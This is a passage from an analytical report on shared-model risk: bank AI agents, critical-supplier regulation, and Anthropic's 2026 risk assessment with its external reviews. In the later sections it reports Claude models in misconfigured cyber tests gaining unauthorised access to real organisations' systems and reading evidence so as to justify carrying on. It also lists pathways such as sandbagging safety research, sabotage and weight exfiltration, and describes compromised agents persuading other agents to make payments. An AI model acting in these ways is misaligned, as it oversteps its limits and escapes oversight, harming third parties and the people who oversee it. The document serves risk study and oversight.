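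The plaintiffs have also had trouble getting the evidence they need. According to Bot Mutiny, Workday has said that the records disclosed in the case contain no ages and that the plaintiffs' expert therefore did not analyse age.

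## Banks whose AI agents share one model

When employers share a flawed hiring model, the harm falls mainly on the applicants it rejects. Banks lend to each other, trade in the same markets and send payments through the same systems, so a mistake that many banks make on the same day can also hurt banks that didn't make it. Financial supervisors therefore supplement microprudential rules, which keep each institution sound, with macroprudential rules, which protect the financial system as a whole.

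Nagaraj and Lee (2026), two Federal Reserve economists, apply this distinction to AI agents in *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*. They start with the risk from a single agent and then ask what changes when many agents run on the same model. Their monograph is preliminary and does not represent the Federal Reserve's position.

### The expected harm from one agent

A bank estimates its expected loss on a loan by multiplying the chance that the borrower defaults, the fraction of the money it would then lose, and the amount outstanding. Nagaraj and Lee use the same structure for an agent:

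expected harm ≈ probability of a harmful action × severity × exposure

The longer an agent works before anyone reviews it, the more likely it is to take at least one harmful action. If each step has an independent 1 in 10,000 chance of being harmful, the chance of at least one harmful action over 100 steps is about 1%.

Severity depends on how much of the damage the bank can reverse. To reverse a bad payment, staff must notice it in time and recover the money. If they notice 80% of bad payments and recover half of those, they reverse 40% of the damage and 60% remains. Exposure is everything the agent can reach, including through permissions it rarely uses. If an agent has about a 1% chance of taking a harmful action over 100 steps, and such an action puts at risk the full $500,000 it can reach, the expected harm is about 1% × 60% × $500,000, or $3,000.

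Multiplying the averages of the three factors underestimates the expected harm when the factors rise together. An attacker who takes over an agent can raise all three by making it act harmfully, hide the evidence and gain access to more accounts. In a simulation with invented parameters, Nagaraj and Lee found that the true expected harm was 2.1 times the product of the averages. Attacks occurred in 3% of the simulated sessions but accounted for 98% of the worst 1% of sessions.

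Banks hold capital to absorb unexpected losses on loans. Nagaraj and Lee argue that agents have no equivalent, because a reserve of money cannot undo a harm such as a leaked customer database. They also cite an irreversible payment, but that example is weaker because the bank could cover the loss from its capital.

### A shock that more agents do not dilute

Now suppose many agents, at many banks, run on one model. Each agent makes ordinary mistakes of its own, and occasionally a fault in the model harms all of them at once. In a slightly simplified form of Nagaraj and Lee's model, the harm from agent i is:

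Lᵢ = M × B + xᵢ

The shared fault occurs with probability p, and B is 1 if it occurs and 0 otherwise. M is the harm the fault causes per agent. The ordinary harms xᵢ are independent of each other and of the fault, and their average is m. The expected harm per agent is therefore M × p + m.

As the number of agents grows, their ordinary mistakes average out. The average harm per agent settles close to m when there is no shared fault and close to M + m when there is one. Expected shortfall at confidence level t is the average over the worst 1 − t of outcomes, so at t = 0.95 it covers the worst 5%. If p is no larger than 1 − t, every outcome with the shared fault falls within that worst share and makes up p/(1 − t) of it. The expected shortfall of the average harm therefore falls only as far as:

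M × p/(1 − t) + m

Take M = 100, p = 0.01, t = 0.95 and m = 1. The expected harm is 100 × 0.01 + 1 = 2. Out of every 100 outcomes, the worst five consist of one with the shared fault, where the average harm is 101, and four without it, where the average harm is 1. The expected shortfall is:

(101 + 1 + 1 + 1 + 1)/5 = 21

Nagaraj and Lee call this limit a floor, because adding more agents cannot lower it. If each agent instead had an independent fault of the same size and probability, the expected harm would still be 2, but the expected shortfall would keep falling towards 2 as agents were added, reaching about 2.2 with 10,000 agents. As with the 1,000 deployments in the first example, a supervisor could not tell the two cases apart by adding up the banks' estimates of expected harm.

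The 21 is an average of two very different outcomes, because in a large group the harm per agent is either about 1 or about 101. At a 99% confidence level, the worst 1% of outcomes all include the shared fault, so the expected shortfall is 101. It stays at 101 at stricter levels, where the formula no longer applies because p is larger than 1 − t.

These are also averages per agent. With 10,000 agents, the total harm in the worst 5% of outcomes averages 210,000. The calculation assumes that p does not depend on how many agents use the model, which is reasonable for an accident such as a bad update. But an attacker may gain more from a flaw that affects more banks, while finding it takes about the same effort. When Nagaraj and Lee include such an attacker, p rises with the number of agents, so adding agents raises the floor. A provider can counter this by making the model harder to attack,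 and a provider with more customers may have more money to do so.

### How a fault passes from one agent to another

A fault can also begin at one agent and spread through shared passwords, shared tools or files that other agents read. An affected agent passes the fault to an average of b other agents. If each agent has 20 connections and the fault has a 4% chance of crossing each one, b is 0.8. If the chance is 10%, b is 2.

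When b is below 1, the chain dies out. At b = 0.8, one faulty agent leads to an average of 1/(1 − 0.8) = 5 affected agents, including itself, whether the network has a thousand agents or a million. When b is above 1, the fault can reach a fixed share, S, of the network.

To find S, consider an agent that escapes. In a large random network where a share S of the agents is affected, an average of b × S faults would reach any given agent, and the chance that none does is exp(−bS). The share that escapes is 1 − S, so:

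S = 1 − exp(−bS)

S is zero up to b = 1 and then rises quickly, to 31% at b = 1.2, 64% at b = 1.6 and 80% at b = 2. At b = 2, a fault that starts at a random agent also has an 80% chance of becoming a large outbreak. Otherwise it dies out early.

Splitting the network into isolated segments limits how far a fault can spread. With b at 2 inside each of four equal segments, a fault that starts at one agent can reach 80% of its own segment but only 20% of the whole network. With 16 segments, it can reach only 5% of the network. Nagaraj and Lee point out that this limit applies only to faults that start at a single point. An attacker who gets into all four segments can reach 80% of all agents. Segmentation also doesn't protect against a faulty model update that the provider sends to every segment at once.

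Faults can also spread through messages between agents, because a compromised agent can persuade others to act. It might tell a second bank's agent that a manager has already approved a transfer. The second agent would then make the payment with its own valid permissions, without any technical safeguard failing. If b is 0.8 through technical connections, an engineer who checks only those connections would consider the network safe. But if b is also 0.4 through persuasion, and an agent affected in either way passes the fault on in both, the total is 1.2 and an outbreak can reach 31% of the network.

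Neither route is above the threshold by itself, so the outbreak dies out if persuaded agents can pass on only the persuasive message. Nagaraj and Lee think the combined threshold is often realistic when agents share a workspace, since the harmful action may itself be writing something that other agents read. They suggest controls that let an agent check where an instruction came from, and that prevent another agent's request from carrying the authority of the receiving agent's employer.

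The exact threshold depends on the assumption that connections are random. Real payment networks have hubs, such as a clearing bank that deals with hundreds of others, and faults can spread more easily through hubs. Supervisors would need a map of the actual connections to calculate b.

### Agents that react to each other

Agents can also make each other's mistakes worse without any fault spreading. A trading agent might sell because others are selling. Nagaraj and Lee represent this by adding a fraction r of the other agents' average harm to each agent's own. In a large group, the average harm per agent then becomes:

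(M × B + m)/(1 − r)

If r is 0.5, all harm doubles, so in the earlier example expected harm rises from 2 to 4 and the floor from 21 to 42. If no shared fault is possible, the average harm settles at 2 instead of 1, and the expected shortfall is also 2 because the agents' separate mistakes still average out. Interaction by itself therefore raises the average harm without creating tail risk. The claim that AI agents threaten financial stability just because they react to each other is incomplete without an explanation of what shock the reactions amplify.

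The exception is when agents follow each other more closely under stress. In Nagaraj and Lee's illustration, rescaled to set m to 1, stress occurs 3% of the time and raises r from 0.1 to 0.6. Average harm is 1.11 in normal conditions and 2.5 under stress. The expected harm is 1.15, but the expected shortfall at the 95% level is 1.94, however many agents there are. The shared cause is the change in how the agents react, so this result would hold even if each agent ran on a different model.

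Using more varied models would therefore not solve this problem. Dividing the agents into groups, with interaction only within each group, would help if stress struck each group independently. With 16 groups, the gap between the expected shortfall and the expected harm would then shrink by about 80%. In a market-wide panic, though, all the groups would come under stress together, so dividing the agents would help little.

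Nobody has yet tested whether AI agents follow each other more under stress. Nagaraj and Lee discuss a 2025 experiment by Hansen and Lee that repeated a study of herding, in which traders ignore their own information and copy others, but used language models instead of finance professionals. The models followed their own information 61–97% of the time, compared with 46–51% for the professionals, which is reassuring. But when the researchers instructed the models to maximise profit, they started to copy others in situations where copying paid. A deployer's instructions can therefore change r, and many banks could give their agents similar instructions without sharing a model.

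### Testing the policy conclusion

Nagaraj and Lee conclude that monitoring and detection after the fact cannot remove the floor. Policymakers can lower it only by preventing the dangerous action or by making fewer agents depend on the same model. If a share g of the agents is exposed to the shared fault, and prevention removes a fraction c of the harm it would cause, the floor in the earlier example becomes:

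M × g × (1 − c) × p/(1 − t) + m

Halving the exposed share reduces the floor from 21 to 11, as does preventing half the harm. Prevention here means removing an agent's ability to do something, for example by denying it authority over large, irreversible transfers.

This formula omits detection because Nagaraj and Lee assume that the harm is irreversible and that detection comes too late to stop it. The conclusion follows for harm that meets both conditions, but not for every shared fault. If banks notice mistaken payments and recover half the money, M and its contribution to the floor both fall by half. The monograph's main text accepts that detection works on reversible harm, but the policy summary in its abstract is worded more broadly.

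Early detection can help even with irreversible harm if the provider introduces updates gradually. Suppose the shared fault always arrives with an update, the provider sends each update to 5% of agents first, and monitoring catches four out of five faults before the other 95% receive them. When a fault occurs, the average harm per agent is then 5 in four out of five cases and 100 in the fifth, for an overall average of 24. The expected shortfall drops from 21 to 24 × 0.01/0.05 + 1 = 5.8. Nagaraj and Lee also recommend gradual rollouts, but they classify them as a way to reduce the exposed share, although the benefit depends on someone monitoring the first 5%. A gradual rollout would not help against a flaw that every agent already has when an attacker discovers it.

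Monitoring is less useful when the monitors also share a model. Nagaraj and Lee derive a limit like the one for correlated forecasters. If the monitors' errors have a correlation of 0.5, any number of monitors is no more useful than two independent ones.

A bank that leaves one model will usually adopt another, which may have faults of its own, so the case for less shared dependence also needs care. Suppose many agents are divided equally among several models. Each model has an independent 1% chance of a fault that causes a harm of 100 to every agent using it, and ordinary harm averages 1.

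| Number of models | Expected harm per agent | Expected shortfall, worst 5% | Expected shortfall, worst 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 21 | 101 |
| 2 | 2 | 21 | 51.5 |
| 5 | 2 | 21 | 23 |
| 10 | 2 | 11.9 | 15.4 |
| 100 | 2 | 4.4 | 5.4 |

Going from one model to five does not change the 95% expected shortfall, because faults become smaller but more frequent and all of them still fall within the worst 5% of outcomes. The 99% expected shortfall falls by more than three-quarters. Using several models would therefore greatly help a supervisor who wants to prevent a collapse of the whole system, but the 95% figure does not show this benefit. The calculation assumes that the models fail independently, although the studies of hiring and forecasting found that different models often share errors.

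The second model's quality also matters. If half the agents moved to one with a 3% chance of a fault, the expected harm would rise from 2 to 3 and the 95% expected shortfall from 21 to 41, while the 99% figure would fall from 101 to 52.5. Whether the move is worthwhile depends on how much worse it is for every bank to fail than for half of them. Nagaraj and Lee's model is not enough to decide this, because the floor is an average harm per agent and leaves out the extra damage when no healthy bank is left to take over.

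All their parameters are illustrative. They checked their formulas against simulations, which confirms the mathematics but not the realism of the assumptions. They regard p as the hardest quantity to estimate, since the industry may have seen one such event or none. If p is the annual probability, 20 years without an event would show only that p is probably below 14%, by the method used earlier for clean tests. With M at 100, that evidence could not rule out a 95% expected shortfall of 101. It is also hard to tell from data on total losses whether banks failed together because of a shared fault, because one infected another, or because their agents reacted to each other, and these causes call for different remedies.

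The mathematics gives supervisors a good reason to find out which banks share a model, because assessments of individual banks cannot reveal this. However, supervisors cannot work out from the mathematics how many models would be enough.

### Suppliers that regulators already oversee

A bank that limits its own agents pays the full cost, but other banks get part of the benefit. Nagaraj and Lee show that each bank will therefore invest too little in prevention, and that the shortfall is largest for banks whose faults can spread to many others. In a simulated network of 200 firms, requiring every firm to invest the amount best for the whole network reduced expected harm by 39%. A single bank also cannot easily make a shared supplier more reliable. Financial regulators have begun to supervise some of these suppliers directly.

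The European Union's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) lets supervisors designate technology companies as critical to the financial sector. ESMA's *The European Supervisory Authorities designate critical ICT third-party providers* (2025) explains that the three EU authorities for banking, insurance and markets began with registers in which financial firms list their technology contracts. They then considered each supplier's importance to the financial system, how easily firms could replace it, how concentrated their reliance was, and its range of services, according to PayTechLaw's *European Supervisory Authorities publish list of critical ICT third‑party providers*.

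The authorities published the first 19 designations in November 2025. The list includes Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud, Microsoft, IBM, Bloomberg and the London Stock Exchange Group (National Technology News, *AWS, Google, Microsoft and others considered ‘critical’ tech providers to financial sector*).

The United Kingdom has a similar regime for "critical third parties". The Treasury may designate a supplier only if it thinks that failure or disruption of the supplier's services to financial firms could threaten the stability of the UK financial system or confidence in it (Compare the Cloud, *The Bank of England Now Oversees Your Cloud Provider*). Designation usually starts with a recommendation from a financial regulator and takes about six months (Linklaters, *UK lays out six-month process to choose critical third parties*).

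The first four UK designations took effect on July 13, 2026, for the cloud businesses of Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle. According to the UK government's *UK financial system strengthened with new safeguards for major technology providers*, the Bank of England and two other regulators can now gather information from these companies, assess their resilience, and make and enforce rules for them. These powers cover only the critical services the companies provide to finance. Banks remain responsible for managing the risks from their own suppliers.

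On November 17, the Treasury designated BlackRock, Bloomberg and the financial technology companies Bottomline, Broadridge and Form3 as critical third parties, which brought the total to nine. *Treasury designates BlackRock, Bloomberg and three more firms as critical third parties* (Wraight, 2026) reports that the government expects the number to stay small. Many suppliers serve both the UK and the EU, and in January British and EU regulators agreed to cooperate in overseeing them (Insurance Journal, *UK Regulators Agree Deal to Coordinate With EU*, 2026).

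None of the nine companies designated in the UK is a specialist AI laboratory such as OpenAI or Anthropic. Nagaraj and Lee wrote in August 2026 that no regime had yet treated the provider of a general-purpose model as a critical third party. Among the nine, Google sells its own AI models, and Amazon offers other developers' models through its Bedrock service. But the Treasury designated both as cloud and technology suppliers and did not mention AI models in its July announcement. A bank might therefore use a model through a supervised cloud company without any financial supervisor examining the model.

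Nagaraj and Lee argue that a shared model meets the criteria for designation exactly, because the criteria concern importance, replaceability and concentration, regardless of the technology. This seems right in principle, but a particular provider might not qualify. If banks could switch to another model within an hour, an outage at one provider might not threaten the financial system. Switching would be harder if they had built their instructions, tests and tools around one model.

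The regimes also fit outages better than shared errors of judgement. Every bank notices when a cloud service goes down, but if a model stays online and makes the same mistake in assessing loans at 50 banks, the banks may not discover the problem for months. The UK legal test mentions failure as well as disruption, so it might cover this case even though the service was not interrupted. Supervisors would still need different evidence, such as how the agents of many banks assess the same test loans. The EU AI Act gives model providers separate duties, but these are not designed around the stability of banks.

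### What authorities have said about shared AI

When the first UK designations of critical third parties were announced, Sarah Breeden, a deputy governor of the Bank of England, said that these suppliers "can introduce new forms of systemic risk" as financial institutions rely on them more. Nikhil Rathi, who heads the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), warned that one supplier's failure could spread through the whole financial system if thousands of firms depend on it. International Adviser's *UK watchdogs to oversee tech providers operating in UK financial services* quotes both. They were talking about technology suppliers of every kind, not specifically about AI models.

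The UK Parliament's Treasury Committee welcomed the first designations but said that, as financial companies use more AI, the government may need to consider designating specific AI firms, according to Lewis Silkin's *UK designates first technology providers under the critical third parties regime* (2026). The committee can press the government to designate these firms, but the Treasury decides whether to do so.

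The Bank of England and the FCA have also asked firms about their use of AI. Wraight (2026), in *Third-party AI reaches 53% of high-materiality systems at UK financial firms*, reports the results of their 2026 survey:

| Survey result | Share |
|---|---|
| Most important AI systems supplied by third parties, 2024 | 35% |
| Most important AI systems supplied by third parties, 2026 | 53% |
| Firms with deep knowledge of the AI systems they built themselves | 77% |
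| Firms with deep knowledge of their third-party AI systems | 24% |
| Firms that rely on suppliers' assurances and contracts | 81% |
| Firms that rate critical third-party dependence a high or severe concern now | 40% |
| Firms that expect to do so in one to three years | 63% |

More than half the firms also struggled to apply their usual model checks to models from outside suppliers. Firms are therefore relying more on AI systems that most of them do not understand in depth.

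However, the survey's figure for third-party AI does not measure how many firms share a model. Banks that buy AI from outside may use unrelated models, or they may unknowingly use the same one through different software companies. To estimate the exposed share g, supervisors would need to know which model and version each important system uses. They could start with the contract registers that EU firms already keep, though a contract with a software company may not identify whose model its product uses.

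With that information, supervisors could test the whole system for a shared fault. Nagaraj and Lee recommend reverse stress tests, in which analysts start from a collapse and work backwards to what could cause it, because past losses are of little use in assessing an event that has never happened. They also recommend limits on how many firms can rely on one supplier, and a charge that rises with concentration, similar to the extra capital that regulators require from the largest global banks.

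A charge would also have to reflect banks' backup plans. If ten banks use five different models but all name the same backup, a failure that disables several of the five could move most of the banks onto a single model during a crisis.

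## Anthropic's 2026 attempt to assess risk across all uses of its models

A financial supervisor can try to find out which banks share a model, but the company that trained the model usually knows more about the full range of its users. In August 2026, Anthropic published a 186-page assessment of whether its most capable models could cause a catastrophe when used by the company or its customers. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) describes the risks as of July 15 and follows a first edition from February. It separately assesses three dangers: models that act against human intentions in high-stakes settings, AI that automates AI research, and AI that helps people make chemical or biological weapons.

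The part on high-stakes settings comes closest to calculating total risk. It covers Claude Mythos 5 and an internal model called Model 2. Model 2 appears to be the more powerful of the two, and Anthropic does not plan to release it, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026).

### Adding up misaligned computations

People usually call a model misaligned if it pursues something its developers did not intend. Anthropic applies the word to a single computation in a particular context. Under the definition that the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *Anthropic Risk Report*, a computation is misaligned if it meets two conditions:

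- a reasonable person who fully understood the situation would consider it unethical, illegal, clearly objectionable or contrary to the constitution, Anthropic's document on how Claude should behave;
- it influences the model's output, or plausibly could.

Anthropic then defines the risk as the "expected total unmitigated catastrophic harm" from all such computations by the covered models. In symbols:

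R = E[h₁ + h₂ + h₃ + …]

Each h is the catastrophic harm that one misaligned computation causes despite any safeguards. A computation in a customer's product counts the same as one in Anthropic's offices, so the formula does not require a list of deployers. Estimating R still requires knowing roughly what the deployers do.

R measures total risk as expected harm. Because it counts only catastrophes, it is also closely related to the chance of at least one occurring. If two catastrophes in the same period are very unlikely, R is roughly that chance multiplied by the average size of a catastrophe.

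Anthropic splits the total into three parts:

R = R(listed) + R(unlisted) + R(engineered)

R(engineered) is the risk from misalignment that a person or an AI deliberately creates. The other two terms cover misalignment that emerges by itself, and they differ in whether the harm follows one of eight pathways Anthropic lists. Four pathways concern research and development at Anthropic: a model might hold back effort on safety research, sabotage particular safety projects, plant flaws in code to help later models, or corrupt later models' training data. In two more, a model escapes Anthropic's control, either by getting its weights out of the company or by running undetected inside it. Only the last two involve other organisations, which are rival AI developers and major governments.

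Anthropic divides R(listed) again, according to whether it already has reason to think a form of misalignment exists and how widely it occurs. Pervasive misalignment appears across a broad range of inputs, so tests ought to reveal it. Context-dependent misalignment appears under conditions narrow enough for tests to miss. Each kind then contributes:

chance that it exists × harm if it exists × share of the harm that safeguards fail to prevent

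| Kind of misalignment | Chance that it exists | Harm if it exists | Share not prevented |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known | High, since Anthropic has seen examples | Low | Low |
| Unknown and pervasive | Very low | No rating | Somewhat low |
| Unknown and context-dependent | Low, combined with harm | Low, combined with chance | Low |

These are words, so they cannot be multiplied. Mowshowitz calls the sum an accounting identity, meaning it is true by definition, and doubts it is a useful way to think about the problem, because nobody knows how to add up the harm from individual computations. Statistical forecasts of rare behaviour could put numbers on a few of the terms, but only for behaviour that a tester can specify and recognise. The formula is mainly useful for showing which judgements the conclusion depends on.

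Anthropic's first claim is that its models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, meaning the ability to deliberately undermine the oversight that the company relies on. If a model lacked this ability, Anthropic would probably have noticed any severe misalignment by now, so the absence of evidence suggests that the model is not severely misaligned. Anthropic accepts that several of its other claims would fail if this one were false.

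That makes the factors hard to estimate separately. Suppose there is a 5% chance that the models have strong covert capabilities. If they do, there is a 20% chance of severe unknown misalignment, and safeguards would miss 90% of the harm. If they do not, the figures are 1% and 10%. Averaging each factor separately gives a 1.95% chance of misalignment and a 14% share of harm not prevented. Multiplying these averages gives an expected harm of 0.27% of a full catastrophe. The correct figure is 1.0%, more than three times as high, and about 90% of it comes from the case in which the models have covert capabilities. Nagaraj and Lee found the same kind of underestimate when they multiplied averages for a bank's agent.

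### Harms outside the sum

Almost none of the harm in the earlier cases would count toward R. A mistaken refund is far too small. Phishing stems from a person's bad intentions, not from misalignment in the model. A model that wrongly marks down the same job applicants everywhere could ruin some people's prospects without causing what Anthropic defines as a catastrophe. A model that made the same honest mistake in assessing loans at 50 banks might cause enormous losses, but Anthropic's definition excludes honest mistakes.

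Job losses from AI and cyberattacks are not among the three dangers. Anthropic discusses job losses in other publications, and Mowshowitz finds the omission of cyberattacks odd. The assessment also leaves out misalignment in models that do not yet exist, except where a current model might cause it.

Anthropic claims that its list of pathways is good enough that the risk from unlisted pathways is low. Its argument is essentially that it thought hard about how misalignment could cause a catastrophe and listed the best candidates it could find. Mowshowitz objects that a company that lists dangers and then prepares for each one has learned little about the dangers it did not think of. The pathways would be better evidence if Anthropic had built its safeguards before checking them against the list.

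The objection weakens the claim about the remainder but does not show that the remainder is large. It also applies more strongly to customers' deployments than to Anthropic's own research, because Anthropic's staff know that work and can imagine in detail how it might go wrong.

### Use inside and outside the company

For known and context-dependent misalignment, Anthropic claims that catastrophic harm from external use is "unlikely compared with internal usage" because there is less external use and it tends to be more conservative. The list of pathways also supports this claim, since a model that helps build its successors has opportunities for sabotage that a model answering shoppers' questions does not.

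Anthropic considers harm from internal use "likely to be mitigated", but harm from external use only "somewhat likely" to be. The comparison therefore depends on a catastrophe being less likely to start with a customer than inside Anthropic. If a catastrophe starting with a customer were a fifth as likely as an internal one, but twice as much of the harm got past the safeguards, external use would still add risk equal to 40% of the internal risk.

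The argument from volume holds for these models. Model 2 has no outside customers, so all its use is internal. A model that Anthropic sold widely could easily be used more outside the company than inside it, and the comparison would then need a different justification.

The argument from conservative use depends partly on operating limits set by customers rather than by Anthropic. Customers presumably give a model less authority than Anthropic's researchers do and restrict its tools more tightly, which supports Anthropic's estimate of the total risk. If many customers gave their agents more authority next year, the estimate would become less reliable even if the model's weights did not change.

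Anthropic can learn only part of what it would need to check this. When a customer uses its interface, Anthropic's systems process the request and the reply, so the company can measure volume and, within its privacy commitments, study what people ask for. But a reply containing a request for a $40 refund looks the same whether the retailer's code pays it immediately, an employee has to approve it, or the retailer is only running a test. Anthropic may never learn whether the payment was a mistake. It knows even less about customers who reach Claude through Amazon's Bedrock service because, as Delcourt pointed out, it cannot observe their use.

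An outside organisation can also have evidence that Anthropic lacks. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, ran Mythos 5 through a cybersecurity exercise, deliberately giving it internet access and leaving out the safeguards that Anthropic puts on general releases. In nine of 43 runs, the model went beyond the exercise and affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). The institute reported this on August 4. Anthropic had not yet reviewed the transcripts when it published its risk assessment ten days later. It published its own analysis of the incident on October 23.

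AISI was an unusual customer, and few deployers would run a model under those conditions. But AISI was looking for dangerous behaviour, so it noticed and reported what happened. An ordinary company whose agent misbehaved in one run out of five might fix the problem without reporting it.

### From "very low" to "low"

In February, Anthropic rated the risk of catastrophe from misalignment as "very low". In August it raised the rating to "low" because of recent disclosures about how models had behaved in cybersecurity tests. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) reports that Anthropic thought its arguments "likely still support" the lower rating, but raised the rating to reflect uncertainty. Anthropic gave the same reason in its later system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1.

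Uncertainty alone can justify a higher risk rating. Suppose Anthropic's arguments imply a risk of 1 in 100,000, but the risk is 1 in 1,000 if the arguments are wrong. With a 1% chance that they are wrong, the overall risk is about 2 in 100,000. Raising that chance to 5% triples the risk to about 6 in 100,000, even though the arguments are the same. Incidents that went unnoticed for months are evidence about how likely the arguments are to be wrong, although The Next Web describes the higher rating as a response to uncertainty and not to new evidence.

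"Very low" would also have been hard to defend as a rating of the total risk. Anthropic rates one part of that total, the risk from deliberately engineered misalignment, as "low". Mowshowitz points out that the total must therefore be at least "low", whatever Anthropic concludes about the eight pathways.

Anthropic gave an instance of Mythos 5 access to internal documents and messages and had it review the draft. The model called the draft largely faithful but one section "more reassuring than the full record supports". It also wrote that senior people had disagreed about whether to raise the rating. Anthropic published the criticisms and accepted them as fair. A model's opinion of an assessment of Claude models is hardly independent, as Mythos 5 acknowledged in its review. The disagreement it disclosed still matters because it shows that people at the same company chose different ratings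 after reading the same evidence.

### METR's review

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, reviewed the misalignment section in October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the risk had been low in July, though they called this their best guess. Their main reason was the models' limited capabilities. They gave less weight to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training.

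They considered the assessment "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Material that Anthropic had withheld from the public version left them less confident in the company's oversight than the public evidence would have. The agreement on the rating therefore lends little support to the method, since a method that could not detect a higher risk would still give the right rating if the risk was no higher than reported.

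METR's conclusion also comes from a limited review. Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the assessment and call their review "relatively lightweight". Anthropic could veto publication and redact any part, but it made no redactions, and METR did not change any conclusions.

An argument based on a model's limited capability covers every deployment, including ones Anthropic doesn't know about, but Anthropic has to make it again for each new model. Mowshowitz reports that Mythos 5 scored 50.3% and Model 2 scored 62.8% on one measure of how well a model could substitute for Anthropic's researchers. By September, Anthropic was already testing the newer Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1.

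METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) is a separate assessment from November, for which METR had much better access to non-public data. METR again agreed that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but thought it plausible that these models had already crossed an early-warning threshold. The main reason for the low rating may therefore not hold for long.

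### Eleven months without a filter

Anthropic's models come with filters meant to block help with biological weapons. A statement about these filters can be true of every customer's deployment but wrong about the model as a whole if another route to the model lacks them. Anthropic found such a route in its own operations.

AI companies pay contractors to produce training data by conversing with their models and rating the answers. Anthropic first deployed models with the biological filters in May 2025, but until April 2026 the filters did not cover the platforms these contractors used. The Next Web reports that about 50,000 people had access and generated roughly 133 million exchanges over those eleven months.

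Anthropic then used Claude Sonnet 5 to search everything the contractors had written. The search flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams and 378 from exercises in which people tried to get dangerous answers. Staff read all the remaining 62, plus 30 chosen at random from the exercises. They found no clearly concerning misuse, though a few conversations could have had both harmless and harmful purposes.

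The 62 transcripts are more informative because staff read all of them. The other 30 were only a sample, so they support a weaker conclusion. By the rule of three, finding no problems in 30 transcripts is consistent with up to about 10% of the exercises, or around 35 transcripts, containing a real problem. The conclusion also depends on the search having flagged the right conversations. Anthropic considers it very unlikely that the gap increased real-world risk, partly because most of the conversations were short, and the counts don't contradict this assessment.

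The gap had a larger negative effect on Anthropic's confidence in its own list of routes. Its February assessment had not considered the contractor platforms, and Anthropic has since corrected the rating it published then from "very low" to "low". It also concluded that there was "an increased likelihood of other, similar issues unknown to us".

A small gap can matter a great deal when the rest of the system works well. If filters stop 99% of the dangerous requests they check, but 1% of all dangerous requests arrive by an unfiltered route, then the filtered routes let through 0.99% of all dangerous requests (1% of the other 99%) and the unfiltered route lets through another 1%. The unfiltered route roughly doubles the number that succeed, and better filters on the other routes could not bring the total below 1%. People with bad intentions may also seek out the unfiltered route, so its share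 of ordinary traffic may understate its share of the danger.

Anthropic also learned of a second episode on the same platforms from outside the company. After a tip in April 2026, it confirmed that a few contractors had used models beyond their assigned work, including Mythos Preview, one of its most capable at the time. This access lasted several weeks, and Mythos Preview was available for about two of them. Anthropic contained the access within 90 minutes of learning about it and found that nobody had taken model weights or reached customer data.

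### A test environment that was not closed

Anthropic regularly gives new models cybersecurity exercises that involve retrieving a hidden piece of data from a simulated network. One outside partner built several of these with instructions telling the model that it had no internet access. A misconfiguration left the internet open, and in a few runs Claude gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems. Anthropic says that neither it nor its partner knew about the misconfiguration until additional checks in July. The checks followed a similar incident at OpenAI, according to Willison (2026).

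On July 30 Anthropic disclosed three incidents. A fourth came to light in August, while the company was collecting transcripts for METR. It had gone unnoticed because the first search missed a set of tests that also had internet access. Anthropic then searched far more widely.

| Search | Material | Result |
|---|---|---|
| July 2026 | 141,006 test runs | Three incidents, in six runs |
| August 2026, while collecting transcripts for METR | A set of tests missing from the first search | One more incident, from January |
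| Wider search afterwards | About 481 million transcripts, of which 9.2 million received a closer review | The same four incidents, and no others of similar or worse severity |

The office of US Representative Casar asked in a follow-up letter which models, dates and types of test the 141,006 runs covered, and whether Anthropic could now affirm that the three incidents were the only ones. Coverage matters because a count of incidents means little without knowing what the search covered.

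The wider search covered about 3,400 times as many transcripts as the first and found all four known cases again, which is reassuring. But four cases are a small test. A search that detected only 47% of incidents would still find all four about 5% of the time (0.47⁴ ≈ 0.05). Anthropic also knew about the four cases when it designed the search. The result is good evidence that such incidents were not common in the transcripts searched, but weaker evidence that there were no others.

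All four incidents arose in tests from the same partner, with the same kind of misconfiguration. They involved four different Claude models, so their common cause was the test environment, not one set of weights. The chance of another such incident depends mainly on how many environments have a similar fault. Dividing four incidents by 481 million transcripts would therefore give a misleading failure rate, because adding millions of transcripts from sound environments would lower the rate however common the fault is.

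The models' behaviour also contributed to the incidents. Anthropic first described the incidents as closer to operational failures, because the models had repeatedly referred to the real internet as a simulation. After a longer analysis, it concluded that the models were misaligned in two ways: they tended to interpret evidence in ways that justified carrying on, and they were willing to risk harm to finish a task. Its testing before release had not revealed misalignment this severe. In a simulated exercise based on the incidents, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, while Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did so about 30% of the time. Anthropic is unsure how far these figures apply outside a simulation.

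The incidents partly support both sides of the argument about total risk. They show the value of a working local limit, since Anthropic believes none would have happened if the test environments had been isolated as intended. The company also found no sign that the models had pursued goals of their own, coordinated with each other or tried to hide what they did. It considers such behaviour unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody tells the model to carry out a cyberattack and released models have safeguards that the tests lacked.

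However, Anthropic's case that the total risk is low relies heavily on its not having seen anything worse. Mowshowitz asks whether the company would notice severe misalignment, given that it did not notice these incidents until events at OpenAI prompted a review. The question is fair, but Mowshowitz overstates the problem by saying that all 141,006 runs had unintended internet access. Anthropic says it believed Claude could have obtained access in those runs.

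### Who could look across deployments

All the large searches covered Anthropic's own activities. The 133 million exchanges came from its contractor platforms, and the material it lists for the wider search consists of tests, training runs and logs from its own work, with no mention of customers' deployments. The counts are therefore no evidence about what the models do for customers. Anthropic could still reasonably start with its own work, where its models have the most authority, and customers would have good reason to object if it read all their conversations.

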